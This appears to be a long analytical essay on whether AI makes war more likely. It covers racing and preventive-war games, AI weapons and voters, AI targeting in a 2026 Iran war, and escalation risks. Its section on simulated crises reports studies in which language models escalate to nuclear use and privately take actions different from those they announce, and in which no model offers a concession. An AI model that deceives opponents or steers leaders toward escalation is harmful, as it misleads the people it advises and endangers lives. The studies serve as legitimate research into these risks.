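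Her argument is about private information, but preventive war can happen without it. In the two-period example, both states know exactly what is coming, and A attacks because of it. Speed makes this worse because it leaves less time to adjust or build trust. Visibility is the more promising half of her proposal, since a state that can see its rival holding back has less reason to attack, though she admits that governments may prefer secrecy. In the same collection, Miles Brundage adds that racing already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and security.

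Rendall and colleagues doubt that one nuclear power would attack another over AI research, but they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. They think a government might take a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, most likely if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. The Cuban crisis supports both parts of their argument, because the United States risked war but the two countries then reached a bargain. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles, and the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey.

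### Racing as a game

A state may also respond to a rival's progress by racing harder. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* uses game theory to study that choice, treating the United States and China as two players who can each push ahead or hold back. According to RAND's summary, both could push ahead for fear of giving the other a decisive edge, or they could decide that the risks of speed outweigh the benefits of being first.

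An invented example illustrates the difference. A country scores 3 if it races alone, 2 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. Each country scores higher by racing whatever the other does, so both race and score 1 when they could have scored 2. Now suppose that any race, even by one country, carries a risk of disaster that lowers both countries' scores by 1.5. If the other holds back, a country scores 2 by holding back too and only 1.5 by racing. If the other races, it scores −0.5 by racing and −1.5 by holding back. Each country now does best by copying the other, so both can keep holding back as long as each trusts the other to do so.

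*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma of this kind. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of interactions between the two countries and likewise finds that shared risks could create conditions for cooperation. Neither result is a forecast, because the outcome depends on how large each government thinks the risk of disaster is. In the numbers above, any value under 1 for this risk makes the race a prisoner's dilemma again.

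A game in which states can only race or hold back can't show when one would attack. Katzke and Futerman connect the decision to race with the decision to attack. Americans who want to race usually assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. If both assumptions are true, China has a strong reason to stop the United States by force before it wins. If superintelligence would bring no such advantage, there is much less reason to race. A government unsure of either assumption could still race as a precaution, but it would be accepting some risk of war for an advantage it might not gain.

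### What states did about nuclear weapons

Nuclear programmes are the nearest precedent, because they too threatened to change the balance of power within a few years. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, and Iraq, already at war with Iran, did not hit back. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued that the raid partly backfired by leading Saddam Hussein to begin a determined secret programme to build a bomb.

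In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed several of its scientists and commanders. American bombers then struck three sites, including the buried enrichment plant at Fordow. Iran fired missiles at Israel and an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire ended the fighting after twelve days. The strikes did heavy damage, but inspectors could no longer verify where Iran's highly enriched uranium was, and the 2026 Iran War followed.

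Governments also considered attacks they never made. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons and knew that the Soviet Union was trying to get them. Some American officers and a few civilians favoured a preventive war, but President Truman rejected the idea. In the early 1960s American officials considered bombing China's nuclear sites and sounded out Moscow about acting together, as Burr and Richelson recount in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). The Soviet government showed no interest. President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, a month before China's first test.

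Burdette and Demelash's variables fit these cases fairly well. Israel expected its enemies to be dangerous and could reach their facilities without unacceptable harm to itself. An attack on the Soviet Union would have meant another world war, and the United States had too few bombs in the early years to be confident of winning it quickly. One State Department study had concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power much.

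The Soviet case fits poorly with the finding that a state is likelier to attack to preserve a monopoly. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, the most destructive ever made, and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it. This doesn't refute the finding, which is about relative likelihood, but it suggests that a monopoly creates much less pressure to attack than the theory might imply. There are too few cases for a precise estimate, but none of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons, and both the United States and China do.

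Iran's experience is also evidence about whether sabotage deters states. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2010, as a model for covert attacks on AI projects. Iran didn't go to war over it, which suggests that states will tolerate a good deal of covert sabotage. But Iran replaced the machines and went on enriching uranium for another fifteen years. The threat of attack may have discouraged it from taking the last step to a bomb, but didn't persuade it to abandon the programme.

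### Who would feel the pressure now?

The United States is well ahead in computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger Data Center Reveals About China's Compute Gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. This compares single sites, not national totals. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than the American company Nvidia. The gap between models is much smaller, with the best Chinese models that anyone can download trailing the American leaders by some months.

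A lead of a few months in AI is now a larger gap in capability than it used to be. In November 2026 the evaluator METR reported that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a country seven months behind the leader has models that can complete tasks only about a quarter as long. If AI also speeds up AI research, the leader could pull further ahead.

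These figures give China more reason than the United States to fear falling behind. But the conditions for a preventive war are mostly missing. China would have little chance of destroying the American AI industry by conventional means, and an attempt could bring nuclear retaliation. Its leaders also may not foresee the decline. Mazarr cites reports that Chinese experts expect gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* says that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. That scepticism might not last if the gap kept growing. IAPS expects Chinese intelligence to follow American projects closely, so Beijing would probably notice a breakthrough.

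The United States would face a more dangerous temptation to attack first if it had AGI and China were about to get it. It has no monopoly on AGI today, and it can try to slow China down by restricting sales of advanced chips, which is far less risky than bombing. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened those restrictions, which a government close to preventive war would be unlikely to do.

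Spying and covert sabotage are therefore much more likely responses to a widening gap than a deliberate attack on either homeland. Taiwan is the most worrying exception. Its factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips, China claims the island, and an attack there would not require China to strike the United States first. Rendall and colleagues fear that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. However, attacking would damage China's own chip supply. China has also wanted the island since long before AI became important, so AI would add a motive to an already dangerous dispute.

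## Do AI-enabled weapons make leaders readier to use force?

Voters dislike losing soldiers, and in a democracy this is one of the main restraints on a leader considering war. Machines that fight in place of soldiers would weaken that restraint. A leader could then decide that a quarrel that wasn't worth a war before is worth one now, even without a shift in power or fear of a rival. Critics of armed drones were making this argument long before the recent progress in AI, and it also applies to AI-enabled weapons.

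### What a cheaper war does to bargaining

In the bargaining example, A had a 0.6 chance of winning and war cost each side 0.15, which left a bargaining range of 0.45–0.75. If machines cut A's cost to 0.05, A will accept nothing below 0.55, and the range shrinks to 0.55–0.75. Peaceful deals are still possible, but A will demand more, and its demands become riskier.

To see why, suppose A makes a single demand, which B must accept or fight. A doesn't know B's cost of fighting, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 0.3. B will refuse any demand greater than 0.6 plus that cost. A larger demand brings A more if B accepts, but makes refusal more likely. On average, A does best by demanding (1.5 − cA)/2, where cA is A's own cost of fighting.

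- If war costs A 0.15, it demands 0.675. B refuses if its own cost is below 0.075, so the chance of war is 25%.
- If war costs A 0.05, it demands 0.725. B refuses if its own cost is below 0.125, so the chance of war is 42%.

A gambles more because it loses less if B refuses. The effect disappears if machines reduce B's losses from war in the same proportion. If B's losses lie between 0 and 0.1, for example, A's best demand is 0.625 and the chance of war is 25% again. This reasoning suggests that machines raise the chance of war most when only one side has them.

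Lower losses from war on both sides are also dangerous because a first-strike advantage can then more easily prevent a settlement. When each side's losses from war were 0.15, a deal was still possible with a mild advantage, where A's chance of winning was 0.7 if it struck first and 0.5 if B did. With losses of 0.05 each, A needs at least 0.65 and B will concede at most 0.55, so no settlement is acceptable to both.

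### Would voters support more wars?

Walsh and Schulzke's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015) tested whether Americans are more willing to support an attack that puts no American soldiers at risk. More than 3,000 people recruited online each read an invented news story about a US plan to use force in Yemen. The attack would involve drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops. Its aim was to hit terrorists, stop mass killings, punish a state that threatened oil shipments, or save a government from violent overthrow. About 300 people read each of the 12 versions.

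People who read about drones expected the fewest American casualties. Whatever the attack's aim, they supported it more than people who read about ground troops did, and usually more than people who read about piloted aircraft did. But the differences were small. Support differed between the drone and ground-troop groups by about as much as it did between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones might tip a closely divided public towards war but would not make an unpopular war popular.

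Even that small effect may have little to do with soldiers' safety. People may imagine a different kind of conflict when they hear that a president has chosen drones than when they hear that he has sent troops. In *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, McDonald and Walsh (2020) ran three more experiments in which they led people to believe that the weather had determined the choice. Support for drone strikes and for ground troops was then the same. This counts against the argument that people support drone strikes because they keep soldiers safe, since drones do that whatever the reason for choosing them. However, a news story about a planned attack can't reproduce the effect of real deaths months later, and a leader deciding whether to fight may worry most about those deaths.

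AI could also change public reactions in ways that remotely piloted drones do not. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country, so a government that replaced soldiers with such weapons might lose some of the support it hoped to gain. But *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) found in experiments that Americans blamed a drone's operator less for killing civilians by mistake when the drone had more autonomy. The experiments did not test whether voters would be equally forgiving of presidents. If they were, AI would reduce the political damage from killing foreign civilians as well as from losing soldiers.

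### When someone shoots down a drone

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and this time Russia responded by bombing Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) used wargames to test whether the absence of a crew explains such restraint. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams, each playing American military planners. In the scenario, an invented country had shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over an American ally's territory, and the teams had 30 minutes to plan a response. Four teams, chosen at random, were told that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three were told that it was a crewed plane, lost with the four people in it.

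None of the four drone teams proposed military strikes, but all three crewed-aircraft teams did. "We are not going to war over a Predator," said a player on one of the drone teams. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the three teams that chose strikes would all have been crewed-aircraft teams only one time in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers, who likewise preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

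The players were not politicians, and no opponent could respond to their plans. But President Trump had reacted in much the same way in 2019, when Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million. "We had nobody in the drone," he said, and the United States retaliated with a cyberattack instead of an air strike.

The low-cost argument concerns the decision to send forces, and Lin-Greenberg agrees with the critics on this point. He told MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* that drones increase the range of situations in which leaders are willing to use force, though the resulting confrontations do not necessarily escalate. Lucas Schleusener writes that players in the wargames described in Lin-Greenberg's book on drones accepted higher risks of escalation when the aircraft had no crews. Governments may also be readier to shoot down a drone if they expect little retaliation,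 as Lin-Greenberg found in another wargame.

The effect on the number of wars therefore depends on whether the rise in incidents is proportionally larger than the fall in the chance that each one becomes a war. If there are 100 incidents a year and each has a 2% chance of becoming a war, the expected number of wars is two a year. Doubling the incidents and halving the chance leaves that number unchanged. Nobody has measured both changes well enough to know whether drones have raised or lowered the number of wars, let alone what AI will do to it.

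The restraint in the wargames also came from the side that had lost a machine, but a country whose people have died in a drone attack has as much to avenge as if a pilot had dropped the bomb. In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), Lin-Greenberg argues that a drone attack offends the target's honour less, and so is less likely to provoke an aggressive response. That may be true of a drone that crosses a border to take photographs, but it is much harder to believe of a swarm that destroys an army base.

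### The hope of a quick victory

Leaders may also go to war because they expect to win quickly. In Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*, Michael O'Hanlon argues that aggressors often have a theory of rapid, easy victory, based partly on new technology. In 1914 Germany had excellent railways and a plan to defeat France before turning on Russia. Hitler sent troops deep into the Soviet Union in 1941 without winter coats because he expected to win before they needed them. American leaders trusted in helicopters and bombing in Vietnam, and in precision weapons in Iraq in 2003. O'Hanlon fears that AI could tempt a government in the same way, especially by seeming to offer a quick way to kill an enemy's leaders.

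These examples show that such theories can be disastrous, but they don't show how often new technology leads to war. O'Hanlon lists wars that began, and estimating the frequency would also require cases in which leaders had new weapons and stayed at peace. Technology also matters more in some of his examples than in others. He thinks Vladimir Putin expected the 2022 invasion of Ukraine to go almost as easily as the seizure of Crimea in 2014. On that account, Putin's confidence came from an earlier success rather than a new weapon.

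Overconfidence is more dangerous when leaders also expect small losses from a war, and a theory of quick victory encourages both beliefs. In the bargaining example, suppose A wrongly believes that AI has raised its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.85. If A still expects war losses of 0.15, it insists on at least 0.70. B would concede up to 0.75, so a deal is still possible. If A also thinks its expected losses have fallen to 0.05, it insists on at least 0.80 and no deal is possible.

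Such a theory might be correct if AI favoured attack over defence. Kempkey and colleagues think that whether AI competition makes a great-power war more likely depends partly on this, and they leave the question open. AI can help an attacker find targets and hit them before they move. It can help a defender just as much by spotting an army as it gathers and guiding cheap drones on to its vehicles. In Ukraine, drones have made it very dangerous for either side to mass troops for an assault, which favours defence on the ground, though bombing from a distance may be different.

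Leaders can also misjudge whether a technology favours attack or defence. European generals in 1914 believed that attackers had the advantage, but machine guns and trenches favoured defenders, and the mistake led to enormous loss of life. AI is changing so quickly that a government could easily make the same mistake.

### What AI has done in recent wars

AI's role is best documented in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces chose targets with Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other data on one map. Palantir had built Anthropic's language model, Claude, into the system. According to press reports collected by The Decoder, the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates, ranked them by importance and recommended weapons.

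The main gain was speed. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what they could have managed without it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that, by the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days.

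On the first day, an American cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, killing more than 170 people, most of them children. It is unclear whether AI was to blame. According to Klare, a preliminary military assessment found that American maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. The building had gone onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the *New York Times* that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology. Both explanations could be true, because people who have to approve hundreds of targets a day have little time to notice that a map is out of date.

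Far more Iranians than Americans have died in the war. Rudaw gives estimates of 3,468 to 3,636 Iranians killed by early April. *Iran war US military death toll rises to 23* (Frank, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had recorded 23 American deaths by late October, 11 of them from enemy fire, and 865 wounded. By these counts, Iranian deaths outnumbered American deaths from enemy fire by about 300 to one. The true American toll may be higher, because *U.S. Casualties in Iran Are Still Rising* (Turse, 2026) reported in June that the official count left out hundreds of known casualties.

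This looks like the kind of war that critics of drones warned about, with few deaths on the attacker's side, but AI is not the main reason so few Americans died. Missiles and control of the air could keep an attacker's losses low long before Maven existed. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days without losing anyone in combat.

The Pentagon estimates that the Iran war has cost the United States more than $47 billion, including more than $29 billion to replace munitions, according to Reuters' *US costs of Iran war rise to over $47 billion* (2026). It is unclear whether the estimate includes repairs to American bases that Iran damaged. AI can find targets faster, but striking each one still takes a bomb or a missile, so faster targeting can make a war more expensive.

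Israeli journalists have reported that Israel's armed forces used AI systems in Gaza to suggest buildings and people to attack, and that officers sometimes approved the suggestions after very little checking. Gaza's health ministry has counted more than 70,000 Palestinians killed since October 2023, but no one knows how many would have died without AI.

Soldiers do not always defer to AI targeting systems. In a study described in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting tool. They tended to distrust its recommendations, especially when an attack would do a lot of harm to people or property nearby. But an experiment can't reproduce the pressure to produce targets in a real war.

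The war in Ukraine is the clearest evidence against the idea that machines let states fight with little loss of life or money. Jungherr and colleagues describe autonomous drones and ground robots as an important feature of Ukraine's defence against Russia. The war has nevertheless killed or wounded hundreds of thousands of soldiers, and rebuilding Ukraine will probably cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Each side's machines can save some of its own soldiers, but they also kill the other side's. The idea therefore fits an attack by a strong state on a much weaker one far better than a war between the United States and China.

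### Did AI affect the decisions to go to war?

AI-enabled weapons are very unlikely to have made leaders readier to use force in Ukraine or Gaza. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, before autonomous drones had become important there. The war in Gaza began after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023 and killed about 1,200 people. Almost any Israeli government would have responded to that attack with force.

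Iran is the only one of the three where AI might plausibly have mattered. American commanders could expect to hit far more targets in a day than in any earlier campaign, which may have made a large attack look more promising. Olson (2026) reports in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* that they also used Claude to simulate battles. But Olson, CSIS and Klare all describe how the United States fought, not why it chose to. Any evidence that AI influenced Trump would probably be in secret briefings, so its absence from public accounts proves little.

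The war also had causes unrelated to AI. The strikes of June 2025 had not settled the dispute over Iran's enriched uranium. That campaign had lasted only twelve days, and American forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, early in 2026. Trump predicted that the new war would be short too. Like Putin after Crimea, he may have drawn more confidence from recent successes than from any technology.

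Whatever the source of that confidence, events closely matched O'Hanlon's warning. Israeli missiles killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, but the government survived. A ceasefire in April gave Iran time to dig out buried missiles and drones. In late October the United States was blockading Iranian oil exports, and the Pentagon was planning for a return to heavy fighting. By then the war was unpopular with Americans, partly because it had raised energy prices, so keeping soldiers alive had not been enough to secure public support.

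## Does AI make a crisis more likely to escalate?

Governments that don't want to fight can still end up at war if a crisis between them escalates. AI could make this more likely by leaving leaders less time to decide, making mistakes when it controls weapons, or giving leaders bad advice. The usual safeguard, a rule that a human must approve any attack, works mainly against mistakes by AI that controls weapons. It helps much less when a president has six minutes to decide or has been given a wrong briefing.

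### Less time to decide

Armed forces buy AI partly to act faster than their opponents can respond. In a crisis, the slower side may fear that it would lose before its leaders had time to think through a decision about nuclear weapons. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks this fear could push governments to adopt launch on warning, which means firing their missiles when sensors report an attack instead of waiting for the first explosion. It could also push them to give local commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons. Either change would leave fewer people with a chance to catch a false alarm.

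An example with invented numbers shows why a few minutes matter. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. In quiet times, when the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real. In a severe crisis, when the daily chance is one in a thousand, the same alarm has a 91% chance of being real. If leaders have time to check a second, independent sensor that also detects 99% of attacks, and it shows nothing, the chance falls to 9%. Without those extra minutes, they would have to decide while the estimate was still 91%.

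According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and choose a response, but manoeuvring hypersonic missiles, which use AI-enabled guidance to evade sensors, could cut that to under ten. This probably overstates the change. Infrared satellites can detect a hypersonic launch like any other, and since the Cold War, a missile fired from a submarine near the coast would have left leaders about as little time. Leaders would mainly lose the later confirmation by radar, but that is the second check in the example.

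President Kennedy and his advisers had thirteen days to deliberate during the Cuban missile crisis. According to AI Frontiers, many of the most dangerous options came up in the first few days, and the Americans had time to reject them.

A government doesn't have to respond as fast as its enemy attacks if it is sure that it could still retaliate afterwards. The danger from speed therefore depends heavily on how safe the government thinks its nuclear forces are.

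### Fear for nuclear forces

A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. To keep this capability, most nuclear powers rely on submarines or mobile launchers that an enemy cannot find. AI might help an enemy find them by combining data from satellites, drones and undersea sensors much faster than human analysts can.

Like Fearon, Horowitz doubts that this would work well enough to matter. A launcher can move after a drone spots it and before a missile arrives. Small underwater drones have little power and can't easily communicate, and watching even the narrow passages that some submarines must use would take an enormous number of sensors. He adds that these obstacles would shrink if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts expect. To show how far experts disagree, he cites a 2017 survey in which AI researchers thought,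 on average, that AI would need about 45 years to do mathematical research, but it took less than ten.

Even if a government is wrong to believe that a rival is tracking its launchers, it may scatter them, put them on higher alert, or let local commanders fire without further orders. These precautions would look to the rival a lot like preparations for an attack. The rival could deny tracking the launchers, but the government would have no reason to believe the denial.

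Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs crisis games at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, tested a similar fear with Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). They had 580 players handle a crisis between nuclear-armed states. Some teams had a way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system, and some learned that their own system was vulnerable. The teams that learned this did not rush to use nuclear weapons, but they were more inclined to automate their nuclear forces or hand authority to local commanders. The three thought overconfidence was the greater danger, because teams that trusted their own hacking attacked the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively.

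The game was about hacking, but its lesson probably applies to AI too. A government that wrongly believes AI has located the enemy's missiles may be more dangerous than one that fears its own missiles are vulnerable.

Horowitz expects that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. On this view, the United States has little reason to automate nuclear decisions, while North Korea and perhaps Pakistan have more. Russia may be an early example, since it considers itself weaker than the United States in conventional forces and President Putin announced a nuclear-armed underwater drone in 2018. Analysts disagree about how close the drone is to deployment.

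### Accidents

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz blames misplaced confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe. The victims were on the same side, so there was no risk of escalation. An accident involving a rival leads to escalation only if the rival takes it for a deliberate attack, or decides to respond anyway.

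*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a RAND wargame set in a future East Asia where AI and autonomous weapons were widespread. To show resolve, players changed how much autonomy their systems had, and the speed of those systems then caused escalation that nobody had intended. The report also suggests that machines might be worse than people at recognising an opponent's attempts to de-escalate. One exploratory game shows only that such an accident is conceivable, but it does suggest that governments might give up control on purpose because doing so looks threatening.

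Automated trading programs reacting to one another helped cause a crash in American share prices on 6 May 2010. Prices fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within roughly half an hour. A five-second pause in trading of one futures contract helped to stop the fall, but two opposing fleets have no equivalent of an exchange that can pause them both.

Governments have usually kept military accidents between rivals from escalating. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles into the American frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. Iraq apologised and said that its pilot had made a mistake, and the United States did not retaliate. The next year the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Its crew had mistaken the plane for an attacking fighter, although the ship's computer system correctly showed it climbing.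 Iran brought a case against the United States at the International Court of Justice rather than going to war. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons, protested but did not fire back.

In each case the injured government had little to gain from a war and had time to find out what had happened. An accident doesn't give a state a reason to fight if it had none before. These cases are good evidence that a single machine error would be unlikely to start a war between two governments that want to avoid one.

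Errors by AI could be harder to contain than human errors. Iraq could explain what its pilot had done, but a government may not know why its own AI system fired. The same fault could also affect hundreds of identical weapons at once, and a rival would be much less likely to accept that as a mistake.

Mistakes are also more dangerous when leaders are already inclined to act. On 4 August 1964 the crews of two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin misread their radar and sonar and reported that North Vietnamese boats were attacking them, when none were. President Johnson ordered air strikes within hours, and Congress soon passed a resolution authorising him to use force in Vietnam. His officials had drafted a similar one months earlier.

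### Bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement or other evidence. In a much-cited 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and they followed its wrong recommendations when other, completely reliable instruments contradicted it.

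Stanislav Petrov is the best-known example of someone who disbelieved such a machine. He was a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when the early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. He told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning, and he was right. Horowitz fears that a country that trusted AI for early warning might have nobody in Petrov's position, or somebody less willing to doubt the machine. The AI would also have to learn from simulated attacks, because there have been hardly any real ones.

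Studies of who trusts machines too much have had mixed results. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from an AI or a human adviser. Over-trust was most common among people who knew a little about AI, and less common among those who knew a lot. But these were members of the public, and when Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants in 2023, they found no sign that the officials followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert. The Israeli military personnel who tried a replica targeting tool tended to distrust it.

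In experiments, officials don't generally defer to machines, but none of these studies reproduced a crisis in which a wrong answer could be fatal and there was no time to check. In a real military, a false AI-assisted claim can come close to causing a confrontation. In spring 2026, an intelligence report containing such a claim nearly led US forces to seize a Chinese ship.

A leader who doesn't trust AI much can still be misled by it. In a second experiment, on the Dutch public, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that people followed advice more readily when it matched their stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants did not do this, but a scandal over a discriminatory government algorithm had recently made the danger obvious to them. Language models add to the problem because they write confidently even when they are wrong and tend to agree with the person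 using them. Johnson did not need much persuading in 1964, and a leader in his position today could probably get a language model to write a polished analysis supporting whichever interpretation of the radar data he preferred.

Opponents and pranksters can also use AI to mislead leaders. According to AI Frontiers, leaders in the United States and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online.

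### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested what language models would do in a crisis. Most of this work builds on *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. In each of their simulations, one model played eight invented countries over 14 days. All five models tested escalated to some degree, often suddenly and with no clear pattern. Some began arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

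Max Lamparth, Schneider and colleagues then presented the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models. The models' choices broadly matched the experts' but could be more aggressive. Small changes in the scenario also affected the models' choices.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reported a much more alarming result. Payne, who teaches at King's College London, had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then privately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that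 this was an accident.

At least one player used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for battlefields, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases were accidents in which the simulation escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which went as far as complete surrender. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

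GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive under a deadline. In open-ended games it was cautious and lost every time to the other models. When the scenario set a time limit, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of them. A model that seems restrained in one test may therefore not be restrained in another. Leaders would also be most likely to consult a model when they were short of time, which is when its advice would be most aggressive.

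Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less escalation. The researchers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, 76 of which were about escalation. They varied the country and the wording and asked each model every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, 8% to 22% of the time depending on the model.

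Part of the gap between 95% and 2% arises because the first figure counts games and the second counts single choices. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns, so the two players made about 31 choices per game. If each choice carried a 1.9% chance of nuclear use, the highest rate for any model in the other study, 45% of games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the set-up. Payne's models were trying to beat an opponent, and in some scenarios they were told that their opportunity might not come again or that their regime was at stake. In the benchmark, the models gave a single recommendation and had nothing to win.

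The benchmark's most useful finding may be that the answers were unstable. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asks once cannot tell whether the next answer would differ. The answers also varied by country, with models choosing a nuclear threat or attack 31% of the time when advising North Korea but 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this difference may reflect real differences in national policy rather than bias.

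### What a simulation shows about a government

None of these experiments shows what a government would do. No state intends to let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons, as Payne himself says. Newer models have also replaced the ones used in both 2026 studies.

AI Frontiers gives good reasons to believe this will last. Political leaders, especially authoritarian ones, trust their own judgement and guard their power. AI would also help little with nuclear targeting, since most targets are large and chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces found no project that used AI for nuclear decisions.

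These arguments are a good answer to the fear that a machine will launch nuclear missiles on its own, but they don't rule out bad advice. According to the article, leaders would be very unlikely even to consult an AI about a nuclear strike. But AI could still influence them through briefings written by staff who use it. If a model never suggests a concession, as in Payne's games, a president may receive a list of options without one, even though nobody decided to leave it out. How often this would happen depends on how staff use the models, which simulations between models can't show.

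### How AI could help

AI could also make a crisis safer. Horowitz notes that leaders would have more time to think if software recognised a missile launch sooner, and that machines might not make the mistakes that tired or frightened people do. In the warning example, AI could speed up the second check instead of replacing it. Armed forces also want weapons that work and that they can control, so they have a strong reason not to hand nuclear decisions to unreliable software.

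He argues that the hopes and fears may each be right at different times. When a technology is new, people tend to trust it more than it deserves. After some accidents, they may trust it too little and ignore a system that could have caught a false alarm. With experience, their trust comes to match how well the technology works. The worst time for a crisis is therefore when governments are keen enough to deploy AI but have not yet solved its problems.

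Horowitz admits that there is little evidence yet to test any of this, and some technologies never go through such a cycle. But the description of the dangerous period fits the present rather well. The US armed forces are adopting AI quickly, and Hegseth has made speed the priority. The pattern also assumes that the technology changes slowly enough for people to learn its faults, but AI models change every few months.

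### What governments have agreed

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting, but it was a statement rather than a treaty and had no means of verification. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have now made some commitment of this kind. According to AI Frontiers, Biden and Xi found it easy to agree because neither would have considered giving that decision to AI.

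The United States and China went further in September 2026, when Xi visited Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue, with the next exchange due that November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) also describes the military part as unfinished work to be sped up.

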